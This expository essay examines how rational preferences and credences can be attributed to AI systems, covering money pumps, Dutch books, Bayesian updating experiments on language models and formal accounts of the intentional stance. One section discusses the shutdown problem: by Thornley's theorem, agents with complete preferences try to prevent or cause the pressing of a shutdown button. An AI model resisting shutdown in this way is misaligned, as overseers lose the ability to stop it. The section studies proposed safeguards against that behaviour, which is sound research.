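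In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth replied that such a trader picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that one choice doesn't reveal a ranking. A program offered A, A plus $1 and B might pick B today and A plus $1 if it faced the same three options again. He concedes that unexpected new options can narrow the trader's later choices, but he proves that if it can rank options within groups but not across them, its choice stays open among at least as many options as there are groups. If the groups were bonds and family firms, it could still choose either the best bond or the best firm.

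### Incomplete preferences by design

Thornley wanted to defend incomplete preferences because he hoped to use them for the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out Thornley's theorem. Under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is left unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. An agent with complete preferences will nearly always prefer one or the other. But if an agent doesn't rank shutting down today against shutting down next week, even as equally good, it has no reason to give anything up to change the date.

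Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that AI systems should allow for incomplete preferences. Developers often train language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and the person must pick one even if the answers are incomparable to them. They may then pick differently on different days, which makes them look irrational to the system. In the paper's model, a system always leaves decisions to a fully rational person, but it stays under the supervision of a less rational one only if it represents its uncertainty about what that person wants.

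They also propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, which violates continuity. Gustafsson's argument for that axiom shows that an agent with such priorities would give up any amount of success at its task for an arbitrarily small reduction in the chance of disobeying a shutdown instruction. Gustafsson calls preferences of this kind fanatical, though a designer might want exactly that. Thorstad is more sceptical of the whole programme, arguing that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs substantial further assumptions and that the proposed solutions impose "a high safety tax" by reducing performance.

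### The Allais choices

Another objection to independence is that many people violate it when choosing between Allais's lotteries. They prefer L2, a certain $2,400, to L1, which offers a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer L3 to L4, which are L1 and L2 with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Thorstad cites among the critics of independence, defends a theory that can fit both preferences. In risk-weighted expected utility, the agent starts with a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose our program's utility is proportional to money and its weight for a probability p is p^1.2, which is a little cautious. It values the lotteries as follows:

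- L1: 0.99^1.2 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.2 × 100 ≈ $2,398
- L2: $2,400
- L3: 0.33^1.2 × 2,500 ≈ $661
- L4: 0.34^1.2 × 2,400 ≈ $658

The program therefore makes both of the usual choices, by a rule that is easy to write down. But a dealer can still exploit it with a money pump designed by Gustafsson. The program holds L2, and the dealer offers to let it pay $1 to settle immediately. If it refuses, someone announces whether the winning ticket is among the first 34. If so, the dealer offers to replace the $2,400 with a $2,500 prize that the program loses if ticket 1 is drawn.

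At that point the program would value the new prize at (33/34)^1.2 × 2,500, or about $2,412, and would accept the offer. It foresees this, so refusing to pay now amounts to choosing L1, worth $2,398, while paying leaves it with $2,399. It therefore pays $1 to avoid an offer it could have refused. A program that would keep the certain $2,400 at the second stage avoids this pump, but a similar pump that starts from L3 will work on it.

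The program's preferences are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the plan it likes best at the start includes a step it won't want to take later. The usual defence is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen introduced in 1990. A resolute trader adopts the best plan and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else. It refuses to pay the $1, refuses the later offer and keeps its $2,400.

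Gustafsson considers several accounts of how this could work and rejects them all. If the trader acts against its preference at the second stage, he thinks it is irrational at that moment. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, that suggests the original ones were flawed. If adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate, it has an option that the original problem didn't include, and a dealer could charge for it. The trader might also care about keeping to plans for their own sake, but he sees no good reason to care about a plan once the reasons for adopting it have gone.

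The third reply is less convincing for software. Before a program meets a dealer, its designer can build it to carry out its plans, so nobody has an opportunity to charge for the commitment. Gustafsson could still say that such a program sometimes acts irrationally, but it would keep its money.

### What exploitation shows about belief

When a money pump succeeds, something is wrong with the combination of a trader's preferences, its foresight and its rule for choosing, but the loss alone doesn't show which of the three is at fault. A trader that nobody can exploit doesn't necessarily maximize expected utility. It might have incomplete preferences and a good memory, or make the Allais choices and stick to its plans.

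A money pump also can't establish whether the trader has beliefs. To set up a fair pump, the dealer must assume that the program prefers some options to others and knows which offers are coming, and this assumption already treats the program as having something like beliefs. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to form a "psychologically real mental ranking", and a record of swaps can't show that a program has one, because a program could avoid every loss without such a ranking by looking up a safe response to each series of offers in a table.

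Foresight gives an observer more evidence about what an agent believes. In the first pump, the bond program refused to swap C for B because it expected a third offer. If the dealer announces that there will be no third offer, the program should accept, since it prefers B to C. If such announcements change its choices in the right way across many different series of offers, we have good reason to attribute to it beliefs about future offers, even though its preferences are cyclic.

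## How a forecaster should change its beliefs on new evidence

Money pumps exploit an agent's preferences, and a bookmaker can similarly exploit its credences. Suppose a forecasting system reports the probability of rain tomorrow and revises its report as new readings come in. One evening it assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. If it treats these numbers as fair prices, it will pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and another $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry. It will spend $1.20 and collect $1, losing $0.20 whether or not it rains. These bets form a Dutch book, because each is acceptable by the system's own credences but together they guarantee a loss. If the system had reported 0.4 for both outcomes, the bookmaker would have guaranteed the same loss by buying the bets from it.

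### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent's credences are safe from Dutch books if and only if they fit some probability function. Credences that fit one are safe because every bet at the agent's price has an average gain of zero under that function. Any combination of such bets also has an average gain of zero, so it can't lose in every case.

For the other half, we can plot the system's two reports as a point on a graph. Certainty of rain is the point (1, 0), certainty of no rain is (0, 1), and the probability functions are the points on the line segment between them. The system's reports, (0.6, 0.6), lie off the segment, so a straight line can separate them from it. The coefficients of that line give the bookmaker's stake on each event, and here the two stakes are equal.

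Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, measures incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. For our system this is $0.10, since two $1 bets yield $0.20. A computer can calculate this score quickly for many events at once, before any outcome is known. A score of zero means that the reports pass every possible test of coherence, but they may still be terrible forecasts. For example, a system that gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.9 every day, and no rain 0.1, is coherent.

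### Is losing bets a fault in belief?

One objection is that losing money is a practical fault, while credences are meant to represent how likely things are. A forecaster that never bets loses nothing by reporting 0.6 twice, and one that does bet could refuse the second bet. Ramsey mentioned Dutch books only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, this has caused considerable debate about what he meant to show.

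One response is that the bets reveal an inconsistency that would exist even if nobody offered them. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* draws on a standard definition of logical inconsistency, by which a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true. On her account, an agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The system is incoherent in this sense because its two bets lose whatever "rain" means.

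The accuracy argument doesn't involve bets. The philosopher James Joyce presented it in 1998, building on de Finetti's mathematics. Each credence's score is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The system's reports of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain have a total score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Reports of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in either case. On the graph, (0.5, 0.5) is the point on the segment nearest to (0.6, 0.6), and it is closer than (0.6, 0.6) to both ends. For every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens, and no set is more accurate than a coherent one in every case. If the aim of credences is accuracy, incoherent ones fall short of it even in a system that has no money.

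The result depends on how we measure accuracy. With absolute instead of squared distance, the errors in the two cases add up to 2 for any pair of reports, so no pair can be more accurate than another in both cases. Defenders of the argument reply that absolute distance rewards misreporting. A system that is 60% sure of rain would expect the smallest absolute error from reporting 1, but the smallest squared error from reporting 0.6. That seems a good reason to reject absolute distance for a forecaster, whose job is to report its credences.

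### A rule for change

These arguments apply only to credences held at a single moment. At noon the system could report a credence of 0.9 in rain, then 0.2 at one o'clock and 0.7 at two, with no new readings in between, and be coherent each time. An observer who attributed credences to it at noon could explain what it did then but could not predict what it would do an hour later. Attributing beliefs over time therefore requires a rule for how they change. Brafman and Tennenholtz's admissibility was such a rule for a robot's sets of plausible worlds. The standard rule for numerical credences is conditionalization.

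Let H be "it rains tomorrow" and E be "the pressure falls overnight". The system's credence in E is 0.5, and its credence in H and E together is 0.4. Its credence in H given E, written P(H | E), is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. By conditionalization, if the system learns E and nothing else, its new credence in H should be 0.8.

Suppose it plans to move to 0.6 instead. David Lewis devised a Dutch book for such cases. A bookmaker who knows the plan arranges three bets:

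1. The system pays $0.80 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and gets its money back if the pressure doesn't fall. This is fair by its credence in H given E. (It is equivalent to two ordinary bets at $0.40 each, one that pays $1 if the pressure falls and it rains, and one that pays $0.80 if the pressure doesn't fall.)
2. The system pays $0.10 for a bet that pays $0.20 if the pressure falls.
3. If the pressure does fall, the bookmaker pays the system $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains. By then the system considers this fair.

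| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure falls, rain | +$0.20 | +$0.10 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Pressure falls, no rain | −$0.80 | +$0.10 | +$0.60 | −$0.10 |
| Pressure doesn't fall | $0 | −$0.10 | no bet | −$0.10 |

If the pressure falls, the system has in effect bought a bet on rain for $0.80 and sold it back for $0.60. The second bet spreads this loss, so the system loses $0.10 for every $1 of stake on rain whether or not the pressure falls. If it had planned to move to 0.8, the first and third bets would have cancelled out, leaving only a fair bet on the pressure. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar set of three bets with a certain loss of two cents, and calls it a diachronic Dutch book because the third bet can't be made at the same time as the other two.

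The accuracy argument extends to updating. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that conditionalizing is the plan with the best expected accuracy, calculated from the agent's present credences. If the pressure falls, our system's credences give an expected squared error of 0.16 for reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for reporting 0.6.

### Planning to update and updating

The bookmaker has to know the system's plan for updating before the pressure falls. If the system has no plan and just happens to report 0.6 the next morning, the bookmaker couldn't have known which side of each bet to take. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) therefore presents conditionalization as a norm on how an agent plans to update, while the philosopher Dmitri Gallow presents it as a norm on how the agent is disposed to update. The two norms differ little for a deterministic program, since anyone with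 a copy can find out in advance what it will report, but a language model that picks its words partly at random may give a different answer each time.

A system with a good plan may also fail to follow it. Suppose it plans to report a 0.8 chance of rain if the pressure falls, but then reports 0.6. Its new credences, 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, are coherent, and no bookmaker who expected it to follow the plan would have set up the bets. To fault the system, we need the additional principle that an agent should carry out its plans, which is about as controversial as resolute choice was for traders. An observer has a simpler reason to care whether the system follows its plan. If it doesn't, asking what it would report if the pressure fell won't yield a useful prediction.

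The theorem behind the Dutch book also assumes that exactly one of the propositions the system might learn is true. Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of three towns, Ashby, Barrow or Corby, and the system's credence is 1/3 for each. A news service will name one town that is safe, but never Ashby. Whether the system hears that Barrow is safe or that Corby is safe, conditionalizing on that raises its credence in Ashby to 1/2. So it will sell a $1 bet on Ashby for $0.33 today and buy it back for $0.50 tomorrow, although it follows the rule exactly.

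The usual diagnosis is that the system has described its evidence too coarsely. It learned not only that Barrow is safe but also that the service named Barrow. If the service picks at random when Barrow and Corby are both safe, conditionalizing on the announcement leaves Ashby's probability at 1/3. The theorem requires that any two different things the agent might learn be incompatible, but "Barrow is safe" and "Corby is safe" can both be true. Gallow argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019) that such assumptions sometimes fail, and that the Dutch book arguments for conditionalization are therefore invalid. An observer should therefore establish what a system can register before judging how it updates.

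### Memory loss

An agent that learns something by conditionalization becomes certain of it, and further conditionalization can never make it less certain. This is a strange requirement for a system that can lose data. Suppose the forecaster records that the pressure fell one night, but its operator deletes the log at the end of the week, and the forecaster's credence that the pressure fell that night returns to 0.5. A bookmaker who knows about the deletion can sell the forecaster a bet that pays $1 if the pressure fell, charging $1 before the deletion, and buy it back for $0.50 afterwards.

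The loss is certain, but the system hasn't reasoned badly. It would be worse for it to keep reporting certainty with no record of the reading. A Dutch book spread over time therefore isn't always a sign of irrationality. The case also violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which an agent's present credence should match the credence it expects to have later. On Mahtani's account of incoherence, the Dutch book argument for Reflection fails, and she leaves open whether there is a Dutch book argument for conditionalization.

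### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Sometimes the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a noisy barometer raises the system's credence in a fall in pressure from 0.5 to 0.7. Richard Jeffrey's rule takes the credences in rain that the system would have if it were certain either way, and averages them using its new credences in a fall and no fall as weights. If its credence in rain is 0.8 given a fall and 0.2 given no fall, its new credence in rain should be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the reading made the system certain of the fall, the rule would be the same as conditionalizing.

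Jeffrey's rule assumes that the reading doesn't affect how rain depends on pressure. It also doesn't specify how far the reading should move the credence in a fall, so it is a weak tool for attribution. An observer can explain any reported probability of rain between 0.2 and 0.8 by some shift in the system's credence about pressure. The observer therefore has to check the shift against something else the system predicts from pressure, such as the wind.

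The order of the readings can matter too. If one instrument sets the credence in a fall to 0.7 and another then sets it to 0.4, the system ends up at 0.4, but in the opposite order it ends up at 0.7. One remedy is to describe each reading by how much it multiplies the odds. The first reading raised the odds of a fall from 1 to 7/3, multiplying them by 7/3, and the second lowered them to 2/3, multiplying them by 2/7. Applying both factors to the starting odds of 1 gives 2/3 in either order, which is a probability of 0.4.

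### Revising all-or-nothing beliefs

If the system is certain that the pressure fell and then learns for certain that it didn't, neither rule applies, because both would require dividing by a probability of zero. The AGM theory of 1985 handles contradictory news by working with beliefs that an agent simply has or lacks. Its name comes from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Let K be the agent's set of beliefs, K + A the result of adding A and everything that follows, and K * A the result of revising K to accommodate the news A. The eight postulates are:

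1. Closure: K * A includes everything that follows from it.
2. Success: K * A includes A.
3. Inclusion: K * A contains nothing that isn't in K + A.
4. Vacuity: if A is compatible with K, K * A contains everything in K + A.
5. Consistency: K * A is consistent, unless A contradicts itself.
6. Extensionality: if A and B are logically equivalent, K * A and K * B are the same.
7. Superexpansion: K * (A and B) contains nothing that isn't in (K * A) + B.
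8. Subexpansion: if B is compatible with K * A, K * (A and B) contains everything in (K * A) + B.

Suppose the forecaster believes that a front will arrive tonight and that if it does, it will rain by morning. By closure, it also believes that it will rain by morning. If the morning turns out dry, the forecaster must accept this and stay consistent, so it has to give up its belief in rain and at least one of the other two beliefs. The postulates don't specify which. An agent satisfies them if and only if it ranks possible worlds by plausibility and revises by moving to the most plausible worlds in which the new evidence is true. If the forecaster ranks a late front as more plausible than a front without rain, it concludes that the front was late, and an observer who sees this revision learns something about its ranking.

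This knowledge may not last, because the postulates constrain only one revision at a time. Suppose that, before learning about the dry morning, the system hears that Oslo has a new mayor. AGM allows this news to change the system's ranking, so that a dry morning would now make it give up the rule about fronts and rain instead. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added postulates to preserve more of the ranking. Under one of them, an agent that hears two contradictory pieces of news should end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had heard only the second.

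The requirement to discard an earlier report whenever a later one contradicts it seems too strong. If the forecaster learns that the northern and southern rain gauges both work, and later that the northern one is broken, the second report contradicts the first. The forecaster must then also discard what it learned about the southern gauge, even though nothing has cast doubt on that. The success postulate, which requires the forecaster to believe every new report, is also open to objection, because a report may come from a faulty sensor.

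*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) used related questions to test language models trained to check facts and answer questions. It examined whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changed the beliefs that followed from it, and whether the model treated logically unrelated beliefs as independent. Most later experiments use probabilities.

### Teaching a model to update

*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) argues that suitably trained language models can hold coherent credences and revise them rationally. The models learned first from carefully designed synthetic texts and then from texts they had generated themselves. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary models on a more practical task.

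A model acted as a booking assistant for a simulated user over five rounds. In each round it saw three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost. It recommended one and then learned which one the user preferred. The user had one of 624 possible sets of preferences and never stated them. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving feedback. For comparison, they wrote a Bayesian Assistant that starts with equal credence in all 624 sets and conditionalizes on each choice. The percentages of correct recommendations included:

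| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Human participants (48 of the users) | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers | 57 | 76 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the untrained Gemma had learned almost nothing about the user. Running thirty rounds instead of five made no real difference, nor did asking models to reason step by step. But training Gemma to imitate the Bayesian Assistant worked better than training it on the user's actual choices, even though the Bayesian Assistant was often wrong in early rounds. Qiu and colleagues had expected that imitating its best guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain. The training also raised Gemma's final accuracy on new tasks, from 37% to 66% on hotels and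 from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products.

With real people as users, the untrained models did well from the first round but didn't improve. Qiu and colleagues think this is because people have predictable tastes, such as preferring cheap flights. A good recommendation may therefore come from a good prior without any updating, and an observer needs several rounds to tell whether a model is updating. After Bayesian training, the models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time, so credences calculated from the user's past choices predicted most of their recommendations.

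### Updating by a model's own probabilities

In the flight task, the experimenters decide what the right credences are, so a model might do badly on such a task and still update correctly from its own assumptions. An example in *AutoDiscovery* (2025) shows how hard this is to judge. GPT-4o gave an expected value of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 facts for the hypothesis and 25 against, that value dropped to 0.51, whereas an explicit Bayesian calculation gave 0.74. *AutoDiscovery* concludes that the model ignored its prior, but the right answer depends on how firm the prior was. In a simple calculation where each fact counts as one observation, a prior of 0.96 worth fifty observations would fall to about 0.73, and one worth a single observation would fall to 0.51. The expected values before and after the evidence aren't enough to determine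 which kind of prior GPT-4o had.

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's updates with its other probabilities. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), the comparison uses the model's own prior over four fixed hypotheses and its own estimates of how likely the evidence is under each. Bayes' rule combines these into the credences the model ought to reach. Chen and colleagues use the term "information processing gap" for the difference between those credences and the ones the model does reach.

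Some methods of giving a model evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a heuristic the model had learned. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities describe the world badly. For example, suppose a model starts with a 0.5 probability of rain and estimates that a fall in pressure is nine times as likely before rain as before dry weather, when it is only twice as likely. Applying Bayes' rule to the model's estimates gives 0.9, but the correct probability is 0.67, so a heuristic that moves the model to about 0.7 gives better forecasts.

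This finding is consistent with the mathematical case for Bayes' rule. In 1988 the economist Arnold Zellner showed that, on a certain measure of information, Bayes' rule is the only way of updating that loses none. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that losing information in this sense means departing from one's own prior and likelihoods, which is different from getting further from the truth. If a model's stated likelihoods don't fit its updates, an observer can describe it either as updating irrationally or as using likelihoods other than the ones it states. The second description is better if it predicts the model's later forecasts, which the observer could check with new evidence.

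If ten news articles repeat one report, a forecasting system that counts them as independent evidence will become far too confident. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an explicit Bayesian update in which a language model estimates how strongly each observation supports an outcome. The system can then give every observation less than full weight to compensate for such double counting.

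### Beliefs that drift

Conditionalization implies that an agent can't expect its credence to move in a particular direction. In the pressure example, the system's credence in rain is 0.5 and will move to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so its expected future credence is also 0.5. A sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one is called a martingale. If the system planned to move to 0.6 after a fall in pressure and to 0.2 otherwise, its expected credence tomorrow would be 0.4, which is inconsistent with its credence of 0.5 today.

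Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this property in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in its context. At every step, they read the probability of each option directly from the model. For Llama 3.1 8B on a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

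Two methods reduced the drift. The first was to begin the list with a few answers the model had given independently to the plain question. On one set of commonsense questions, accuracy was 50% without these answers, 78% with five of them, and 78% when the model just answered once. The second was to train the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. Across 50 questions from three benchmarks, this training substantially reduced the drift in both models tested.

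Passing such a test is necessary for Bayesian updating but far from sufficient, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gave every option the same fixed probability forever would pass. The test also gives the model no new evidence about the question, only its own previous answers, so it can detect unjustified changes but can't show whether the model responds properly to evidence.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same idea to models that receive experimental data. It tests whether a model's current credence predicts the direction of its next change, which shouldn't happen. It also compares how much credences move with how much uncertainty they remove. When our forecaster goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the squared change is 0.09, and its uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. For a Bayesian, the two are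 equal on average. A forecaster that keeps jumping to 0.9 and back to 0.5 moves a lot without any lasting reduction in uncertainty. The models in this study overreacted to new data, and most of the movement came in the first step, when they largely overwrote their priors.

### Reasoning models and long conversations

Newer models can do much better if they reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues built a game called ProteinWorld, in which a model uses up to six experiments to work out which of eight invented classes an unknown protein belongs to. The prompt gives the model the prior and the exact probabilities of the results. They also tested models on twenty questions about animals, where they judged a model's updates by its own estimates of how well each animal fitted the answers.

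Without reasoning, every model departed from Bayes' rule in both games. As evidence accumulated, the gap between the model's credence in the right answer and a Bayesian agent's rose above 30 percentage points. With reasoning, the models answered the simple version of ProteinWorld almost exactly right, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian agent. In the game of twenty questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but made up the results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

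ProteinWorld mainly shows that models can carry out Bayesian calculations when they have all the numbers. Twenty questions is closer to a test of whether a model's own credences stay consistent over time, and models had less success with it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise found that models playing strategic games could update in a roughly Bayesian way at first, but that this ability deteriorated over long interactions. It also noted that models that depart from Bayesian updating are harder for people to predict. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) similarly argued that coherent agents are easier to understand and steer, and found that larger models updated more coherently across five model families.

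When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate chats, the answers were incoherent far more often than in a single chat. They attribute this to the lack of a persistent representation shared between chats, and suggest giving an AI scientist an explicit record of its credences to carry from one conversation to the next. An observer could then treat its reports in different conversations as those of a single forecaster, and use its current credences to predict its later ones.

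## Whether every system can be interpreted as an agent

A forecasting system reports credences that an observer can test, but most devices report none. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that an observer who knows only a device's policy, meaning how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, can still interpret it as an agent. This holds for every device, even a box that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. The observer knows nothing about the device's circuits, purpose or surroundings, and may choose any beliefs and any goal that fit the policy. Brafman and Tennenholtz's observer, by contrast, knew the robot's goal, and Ramsey's could offer bets.

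### Permissible attributions

McGregor and his co-authors describe a device as a transducer. At each step, a transducer produces an output, possibly at random, and receives an input. It then becomes a new transducer, which describes the device's later behaviour. After printing its first 0, for example, the box becomes one that prints 1, 0, 1, 0. Only outward behaviour counts, so two boxes with different circuits and the same policy are the same transducer.

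The observer describes the device's beliefs and goal with another transducer, a "teleo-environment". It receives the device's outputs and supplies the device's inputs. At every step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the device can't see. The device's supposed goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. A teleo-environment represents the world as the device believes it to be, which may be nothing like the device's actual environment.

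An attribution is permissible if the device's policy is optimal for the teleo-environment, meaning that no other policy is more likely to succeed. The observer can then consistently describe the device as an ideally rational agent with those beliefs and that goal.

Every device has a permissible attribution, because an observer can always describe it as an agent in the "doom" environment, where success never occurs whatever the device does. All policies are equally bad there, so all are optimal. Since this description fits every policy, it doesn't help the observer predict what the device will do.

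A stricter requirement is that the device's policy be the only optimal one. Someone who knew the beliefs and the goal could then work out exactly what the device would do. McGregor and his co-authors say that such a teleo-environment "specifies" the policy, and they prove that some teleo-environment specifies a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

A random policy is never the only optimal one. If a box prints 0 first with probability 0.7 and 1 first with probability 0.3, its probability of success is a weighted average of the probabilities for two other boxes, one that always starts with 0 and one that always starts with 1. At least one of those two must be at least as likely to succeed as the random box.

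For deterministic devices, the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives a recipe. Applied to the box that prints 0, 1, 0, 1, it yields this teleo-environment:

1. At each step, success occurs with probability 3/4.
2. If the box prints the next digit of 0, 1, 0, 1, the following step works the same way.
3. If it prints anything else, the environment turns into the doom environment.

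The alternating box gets unlimited chances, so it succeeds with probability 1. A box that prints 0, 1, 1 gets only three chances, so it fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64. (It still gets the third chance because the wrong digit affects only later steps.) Any other departure from alternation also leaves some risk of failure. The 3/4 is arbitrary, but it can't be 1, because then the box would be certain to succeed at the first step whatever it printed.

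Under this interpretation, the box believes that it has no chance of a good outcome unless it prints exactly what it does print. A clock or a table of canned responses can be interpreted the same way.

Other teleo-environments specify the same box. The box might believe that a lamp it can't see is alternating between off and on, and want a prize that it can win by matching the lamp. If each match offers half the chance of winning that the previous one did, missing even one lowers the box's overall chance. Savage's theorem also allows different credences for the same preferences, but simple transformations relate those alternatives. McGregor and colleagues point out that rival teleo-environments can be of "very different character". They call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because optimality for some goal is not a special feature that an experimenter could detect in a device's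 behaviour.

### Acting as if the goal is still ahead

The framework also yields a rule for how attributed beliefs change. Suppose a prize is under one of three cups, and a searcher has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that it is under each. The searcher has time to lift two cups. It succeeds if it lifts the right one, but it can't detect the prize and nobody tells it when it has succeeded.

The searcher lifts the first cup and learns nothing, so conditionalization leaves its credences at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first cup still has the highest credence, but lifting it again can't improve the searcher's chance of success. If the prize is there, the searcher has already succeeded, so its next move matters only if the prize is elsewhere. It should therefore act as if it had failed, dropping the first cup and dividing the other two credences by 0.5. They become 0.6 and 0.4, and the searcher lifts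 the second cup. Its total chance of success is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for lifting the first cup twice.

McGregor and colleagues call this rule value-laden filtering. Filtering is step-by-step Bayesian updating about a changing situation, and this version is value-laden because the device also conditions on not having reached its goal. They prove that if an attribution is permissible now, updating it by this rule keeps it permissible after any further inputs and outputs.

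An observer who prefers ordinary conditionalization can also describe the searcher that way, by attributing a different goal to it. Suppose the searcher believes that someone removes the prize the first time it lifts the right cup. After one lift, it has a credence of 0.5 that there is nothing left to win, 0.3 that the prize is under the second cup and 0.2 that it is under the third. The second cup is again the best choice. McGregor and his co-authors prove that such a replacement always exists. The two descriptions differ on whether the searcher thinks it has probably won, but they predict the same behaviour.

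The theorem guarantees only that the updated attribution is among the permissible ones. An observer can always describe an optimal device as updating its beliefs. Brafman and Tennenholtz similarly found that admissible belief change was "almost free". The description is therefore weak evidence that anything inside the device is being updated.

### Limited memory

All this assumes that the device could have followed any policy. To model a device with limited memory, McGregor and his co-authors compare its policy only with others in a restricted class. Their main example adapts the absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver needs to take the second but cannot remember passing any. A driver who always turns leaves at the first exit, and one who never turns stays on the motorway forever. A driver who turns with probability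 p at every exit succeeds with probability (1 − p)p, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2.

A random policy is therefore the only optimal one for a driver without memory. With unlimited memory, a random policy is never the only optimal one. Value-laden filtering also fails here, because once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated attribution is a belief that the next exit is the right one. The best policy in that situation is to turn with certainty, but the driver still turns only half the time.

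Filtering can fail even without randomness. McGregor and colleagues also describe a deterministic machine with a fixed number of memory states that has to perform a special opening action and then copy each input it receives. It must use one of its states for the opening action, so it copies imperfectly from then on. Filtering is guaranteed to work if the class allows splicing, meaning that a device can follow one policy until a particular history occurs and then switch to any other policy in the class. Devices with a fixed number of memory states lack this guarantee because they can't always recognise the history.

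The observer can also adjust the choice of class. If the class contains only the device itself, the device is automatically the best in it, so every attribution is permissible.

### Utility functions over histories

Requiring the attributed beliefs to be true might exclude the trivial attribution, which gives the box bizarre beliefs, but the observer can still account for the box's behaviour by giving it a bizarre goal instead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that in any environment, any policy is optimal for some reward function, and that a deterministic policy can be the only optimal one. The reward function penalises every action that the policy never takes.

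If a device's actions depend on its past, the reward can depend on the whole history. For example, the bond-trading program that pays $1 to keep a bond it already has maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it pays and 0 to all others. The claim that a machine maximises expected utility is therefore compatible with any behaviour unless there is a limit on what the utility function may depend on. Money-pump arguments set such a limit by assuming that the trader cares about bonds and dollars and not about the sequence of trades.

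### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest attribution doesn't work either. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, and for any π and R, some planner satisfies this condition. They assume that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more observation can't help.

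Suppose a chess player keeps overlooking knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Each of these pairs produces exactly her moves:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, except that she misses forks |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these moves | She always picks the move she values most |
| To avoid exactly these moves | She always picks the move she values least |
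| To lose | She reverses her goal, then plans sensibly except that she misses forks |

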